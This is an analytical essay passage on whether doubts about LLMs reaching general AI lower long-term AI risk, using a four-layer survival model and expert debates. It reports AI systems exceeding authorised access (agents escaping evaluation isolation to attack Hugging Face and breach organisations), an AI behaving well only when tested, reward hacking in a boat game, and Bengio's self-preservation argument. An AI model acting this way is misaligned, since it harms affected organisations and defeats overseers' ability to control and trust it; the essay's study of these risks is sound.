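Researchers may not revise their views that much in practice. The institute asked its panel in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

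The passage of time is also evidence. If general AI has not arrived by 2035, someone who started with p = 0.7 and the inputs in the first table should lower p to 0.52, and someone who started at 0.2 should lower it to about 0.11. After those nine years, the first person would still think it slightly more likely than not that current methods suffice.

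## What the answer does to the case for long-term AI risk

General AI could arrive and do no great harm, so a forecast of its arrival is only half of the case for long-term AI risk. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the case into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, near-extinction, or a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They leave out a future in which AI holds political power but people keep much of their personal freedom. If that lasted, it would also be a permanent loss of human control, so their estimates cover slightly less than all long-term AI risk.

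They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, people ban the research.
- With alignment, powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- With oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

Someone who uses the tree-and-moon argument against worrying about AI is arguing for a technical plateau.

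### What a plateau does to the numbers

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. They calculate the total risk by multiplying the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Instead of defending one set of numbers, they work through the estimates of several imaginary people. An "alignment fan", for example, gives the technical plateau a 10% chance, the cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The risk is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

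The next table keeps each person's other three numbers and changes only the chance of a technical plateau. The values 5%, 50% and 90% appear in the paper's examples.

| Person | Chance that the other three layers fail | Risk if a technical plateau has a 5% chance | Risk at 50% | Risk at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 72.9% | 69.3% | 36.5% | 7.3% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 50.4% | 47.9% | 25.2% | 5.0% |
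| Alignment fan | 24.0% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Moderate optimist | 12.5% | 11.9% | 6.3% | 1.3% |

Raising the probability of a plateau from 5% to 90% divides everyone's estimate of the risk by 9.5. So if the tree-and-moon argument supports a plateau, it is a good reason to worry much less. It doesn't make the risk negligible, though. A pessimist who is 90% sure of a plateau still sees more risk than a moderate optimist who is 50% sure. The paper similarly argues that if the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance, extremely powerful AI has at least a 20% chance, and keeping the risk under 5% then takes at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work.

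In the four-layer calculation, disaster happens only if all four layers fail, so it already allows for the argument sceptics sometimes make that disaster requires a long chain of events and any break would prevent it. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that humanity is destroyed is 6.25%, which is high. To lower it to one in 10,000, a person has to be 90% confident that each layer will hold, and Cappelen and colleagues think nobody should be that confident. But their numbers are only illustrations, and someone who counted a fifth layer would get a lower figure.

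The table also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the other layers don't depend on the first. Suppose someone expects a plateau because intelligence is very hard to engineer, and a company builds general AI anyway. The company will probably have used an unfamiliar method, which could make alignment and oversight harder, but it may also have taken many decades, which could make them easier.

### How much a plateau has to rule out

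Cappelen and colleagues are thinking about the next few thousand years. Most critics of LLMs expect another method to succeed much sooner, so they aren't predicting a technical plateau on that timescale. Cappelen and colleagues consider Marcus's view that planning can't come from scaling, and the worry that developers will run out of human text. They argue that these problems matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia.

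If, as in the earlier rough count of breakthroughs, an idea that would supply what general AI needs arrives about once every 60 years, the chance that none arrives is 19% over a century and about one in 17 million over a thousand years. That rate is too rough to trust over a thousand years, but a plateau that depends only on a missing idea is unlikely to last that long. To argue that a plateau is permanent, a sceptic needs something like Landgrebe and Smith's claim that general AI is impossible.

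A technical plateau also has to rule out more than general AI. Cappelen and colleagues count it as a plateau only if no AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, either by itself or in the hands of a terrorist group. A system that could only design dangerous pathogens might break the plateau without being general. A ceiling at human level would also be too high. The paper describes a future in which millions of AIs, each about as capable as a person, control large parts of the economy and many weapons.

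### How critics have used the argument

In *Be it resolved* (2021), an episode of Canada's Munk Debates podcast, Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated whether trying to build "true AI" seriously endangers humanity's survival. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that it does. According to a summary by the Computing Community Consortium, a research body on whose council Mitchell sat, he compared AI to King Midas because developers give a system one fixed objective, such as getting clicks on a web page, and nothing else affects what the system does. Russell wanted a new foundation for AI, but said we don't know how long that will take or how long we have left.

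Mitchell answered that superintelligence is not a short-term existential risk because "we are far from reaching that stage". She cited seven decades of research that had proved much harder than people expected. She thought surveillance, racial and gender bias, and untrustworthy systems deserved more attention. The monkey in the tree doesn't appear in the published summaries, but her reasoning resembled that of her paper from the same year, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

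This doesn't fully answer Russell, whose case requires only that superintelligence, however distant, might arrive before the safety work is finished. Seven decades of slow progress are some evidence about when general AI will arrive, but not that safety research will be quicker.

Mitchell also attacked the second premise. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a blog post about the episode, she said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do some simple task would lack common sense that even people have, so it would be a mistake to call it superhumanly intelligent. The post suggests that the two speakers meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful. If so, the machine would be just as dangerous under her definition, even though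 we wouldn't call it intelligent. A machine could also have the common sense to understand what people want and still not act on it. In his reply to Mitchell's paper, Ngo pointed out that sociopaths have common sense too.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected many arguments like Mitchell's and sorted them by the kind of mistake they think each involves. This makes the survey more useful as a catalogue than as a neutral judgement. Several entries resemble the tree-and-moon argument. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people confuse real advances in one aspect of AI with the much larger problem of building "sentient volitional intelligence". The computer scientist Michael Littman says proposing specific safety mechanisms for general AI is like trying to engineer airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars".

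The survey's main reply is that safety mechanisms may take longer to develop than general AI itself, so a distant date is no reason to wait. It also responds to the well-known comparison of worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People are already spending huge sums on more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe, drink or eat. This is a good reply to someone who thinks the problem is merely distant, but a weaker one to a tree-and-moon critic, who doubts that the spending will lead to general AI at all.

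The blogger Scott Alexander had a similar argument with his readers. He had made fun of people who say that AI's present harms show that its future dangers aren't real, comparing them to someone who says that climate change can't cause famine in 2100 because it is causing wildfires now. In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander (2021) quotes a reader who rejected the comparison. The reader wrote that climate change is the same process now and later, whereas nobody can be certain that narrow AI leads to superintelligence.

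Alexander replied that his critics were looking at trained systems instead of the algorithms that train them. A formula for deciding who gets parole can't play chess, and nobody expects it to become superintelligent. But the learning algorithm that mastered Go could also master chess and shogi. He expected developers to build algorithms that could learn any game, then any skill, then whole careers. He thought the path to general AI was "pretty straight", though he allowed that reproducing human motivation and attention might take a real change of approach.

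His reply is better than a list of AI's victories, because it identifies something that has been getting more general. Since then, LLMs have become far better at the skills he mentioned, such as writing. But Sutskever and Sutton think current methods can't produce a system that learns a career. If they are right, AI's present and future harms don't form the single continuum that Alexander's climate comparison requires.

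Another reader complained that people talk as if general AI were five or ten years away and, when challenged, say that even a small probability would justify the research. Alexander pointed to forecasts on Metaculus, which at the time gave a 25% chance of a global catastrophe this century and a 23% chance that AI would be involved if one happened. Together they imply about a 6% chance of a catastrophe involving AI, which is unlikely but still frightening. The reader still had a point, because claiming that general AI is near requires different evidence from claiming that it poses a small risk. The tree-and-moon argument is a serious objection to the prediction that general AI will arrive within five years, but a much weaker objection to a 6% risk over eighty years.

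More recently, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that policymakers should focus mostly on more urgent harms because general AI seemed remote. One reason it gave was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Little more than a year later, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. The urgent harms are still urgent, but anyone who ranks risks by how far away they seem has to keep reassessing how far away they are.

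### More time, perhaps with less warning

If general AI needs a new method, people probably have longer to prepare, and some plan to use that time to watch for warning signs. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested looking for "canaries", early achievements that would show that general AI was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, objects that this works only if there is ample time between those achievements and general AI.

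Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that people would even agree they had seen a sign that general AI was near. He describes a 1968 experiment in which groups of three students completed a questionnaire while the room filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when seated with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they don't want to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it rings, everyone knows it's acceptable to leave.

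Yudkowsky expects many signs that general AI is approaching, but none that everyone will accept as a warning, because people can always argue about what a success means. He thought we learned more about chess than about AI from Deep Blue's victory, but he took AlphaGo's more seriously because its methods were more general. Still, he admitted that anyone could say Go had turned out to be easy. The tree-and-moon argument lets people dismiss any success this way, whether or not they are right.

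Yudkowsky also thinks experts are bad at judging how close they are to a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. These examples show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often, because Yudkowsky chose cases where the experts were wrong. He grants that other people said "decades" and were right.

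At one conference Yudkowsky asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. By his account, the two years would have ended around late 2018. Language models passed 90% in 2019, so the forecast was probably right, but it would have been wrong had it covered another year or so.

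He also listed what would finally persuade researchers that general AI was imminent. One item was an AI that seemed pretty smart in conversation, and he said that by then it would already be general AI. LLMs have talked fluently since at least 2022, and researchers still disagree about whether general AI is close. He was right that they wouldn't agree, but this sign seems to have come well before general AI.

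If general AI comes from a new method rather than from LLMs, there could be even less warning. People can at least track LLM progress with measures such as METR's time horizon, but a method that nobody has invented yet has no trend to track. Once invented, it might improve quickly, because developers could run it in data centres already built for LLMs. Critics who doubt that LLMs will lead to general AI therefore have reason to expect it later but more suddenly.

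LeCun disagrees that general AI will arrive suddenly. In June 2023 The Hub, a Canadian news site, interviewed the four people who later spoke in a Munk Debate on AI. LeCun and Mitchell opposed the claim that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark supported it. LeCun said that general AI won't just emerge, and that engineers will build systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and gradually make them smarter. On timing, Bengio said he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because people had taken decades to do very little about climate change.

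Warning also helps only if people act on it. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the likelier routes to a ban on research into more powerful AI. They imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody demands a ban, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They want more work on turning accidents and near misses into restrictions, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

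### Whether present safety research will carry over

LeCun told The Hub that nobody can yet make human-level AI safe because nobody has invented it, and that trying would be like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. One of Alexander's readers gave a similar example set in Constantinople in 1400. A military engineer sees that gunpowder weapons keep getting more powerful and warns that they will one day destroy whole cities. He is more or less right, but a gunpowder safety committee can do nothing useful about nuclear weapons because nobody has discovered uranium. This objection differs from the tree-and-moon argument because the engineer has correctly foreseen the danger but still can't work on it.

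Alexander replied that such comparisons assume their conclusion. The same engineer would have been right to worry about slightly bigger cannons, which the Ottomans used to take the city in 1453. So the argument depends on whether general AI is more like the next cannon or a nuclear bomb.

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that safety researchers should concentrate on "prosaic AGI", general AI that developers build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought the chance of developers building it was more than 10%. He saw no reason for researchers to wait, because if it were built, they would learn little along the way that made alignment easier. He also thought any other kind of general AI would probably use many of the same techniques.

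He set a limit on how much productivity safety researchers could lose by not knowing which design general AI will have. Suppose each possible design needed completely different safety work, and the most likely design had a 25% chance. Researchers who prepared for that one would waste their effort three times out of four, so knowing the right design in advance would make them at most four times as productive. Not knowing would make their work less productive, but not pointless. The calculation fails if nobody can list the possible designs. The engineer in Constantinople couldn't have given any probability to a fission bomb, and critics who think general AI needs an unknown idea can say that we are in his position.

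Some safety research has already carried over from one kind of AI system to another. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train GPT-3's successors to follow instructions. These language models are very different from simulated robots, but both are neural networks that learn from rewards, so the example doesn't show that the method would work on a system that learned in an entirely different way.

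More time only sometimes makes up for lost relevance. In the invented example below, safety researchers produce one unit of work a year.

| What happens | Years until general AI | Years of work on the right method | Share of earlier work that still applies | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 10 | 10 | None needed | 10 |
| A new method matures slowly | 30 | 5 | 30% | 12.5 |
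| A new method matures quickly | 30 | 1 | 10% | 3.9 |

In the last row, researchers have twenty more years than in the first and end up with less than half as much useful work.

How much of the research carries over probably depends on the kind of research. Brookings describes a program whose developers wanted it to win a boat-race-style game but rewarded it for points, so it learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing. Alexander mentions an AI that learned to recognise when it was being tested and behaved well only then. Neither system was an LLM. Any system that learns from a score could exploit the score, so research on that problem seems more likely to carry over than a fix for a flaw in one network design.

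### Serious harm without general AI

Even if the tree-and-moon argument is right about current methods, a narrow system could still cause a disaster in a domain as large as biology or computer security, and the harm could spread beyond that domain. This weakens Brookings's reassurance that narrow systems can do harm only within particular domains.

Misuse is the clearest case of a risk that doesn't depend on whether the AI involved is general. Before the 2023 debate, Mitchell said that bad actors were the only plausible route to an existential threat from AI. She still didn't believe in that threat, because she doubted that AI would give people a new and uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity, and because society has many layers of protection. LeCun thought that people with good intentions would always have more money and better AI than bad actors, and cited the use of AI to remove terrorist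 propaganda from social media. His argument works when defenders can clean up after an attack, but it is less reassuring when a single successful attack does lasting damage before anyone can respond.

Tegmark described a slower danger, in which companies that keep human workers and managers lose to companies that replace them with AI, and armies and governments face the same pressure. People end up with no control and no economic value, even though nobody attacks anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops this kind of argument. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to object.

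This danger depends more than misuse does on how capable AI can become. Tegmark's version assumes AI that is better than people at every job. If AI stops well short of that, employers and states will still need people for the rest, which is roughly why Mitchell told The Hub that she didn't expect the danger to materialize. Many narrow systems together could still weaken people's position considerably. Nobody knows how much work AI would have to take over before governments could safely ignore the public.

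The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe through an accumulation of smaller harms. Manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption each weaken institutions and make the others worse, until a society can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. This argument requires very little from AI beyond what it can already do. Mitchell has warned about several of these harms herself, but she doesn't think they add up to an existential threat, because complex societies are resilient as well as fragile. Both views are plausible, and it's hard to see what evidence short of a collapse would settle the matter.

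In 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems without authorisation. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security evaluation, had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. People regained control, and the incidents were nowhere near an existential catastrophe, but they count against the expectation that developers can safely keep a system isolated while they make it smarter. They also show that a system can take serious unauthorised actions while researchers still disagree about whether it is general.

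### If current methods do lead to general AI

If current methods suffice, nobody can count on a technical plateau, and the risk is the chance that the other three layers all fail. For the moderate optimist, the risk would only double, from 6.25% to 12.5%. It would be 72.9% for the pessimist and 0.1% for a strong optimist, who gives every layer a 90% chance of working. People who agreed completely about LLMs could therefore still differ about the risk by a factor of more than 700.

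They would differ partly about goals. Bengio argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off, and therefore to control its surroundings. LeCun thinks that people want to dominate because they evolved as a social species, and that engineers can simply build machines without that desire, which he points out orangutans also lack. But Bengio's argument doesn't require a desire to dominate, only a goal that people might get in the way of. Cappelen and colleagues add that people and AI would compete for scarce resources, and that people's plans to control AI would create conflict.

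LeCun's optimism also depends on his view of LLMs. He told The Hub that if someone reached human-level intelligence just by scaling them up, the resulting systems would be "intrinsically unsafe". He wasn't worried, because he didn't believe it would happen and had a different design in mind. If he turned out to be wrong about scaling, he would also have to lower his confidence in alignment, so his estimate of the risk should rise by more than the table suggests.

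Oversight would have to work for a very long time. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it could stay reliable, because developers tend to use any gain in safety to build something more powerful. A ban faces a similar problem, since every country and company would have to give up the benefits of better AI. But LeCun notes that people abandoned nuclear-powered cars because they were too dangerous, and Tegmark says that biologists chose not to clone human beings although there was money in it. Those decisions were probably easier, because few people had come to rely on either technology.
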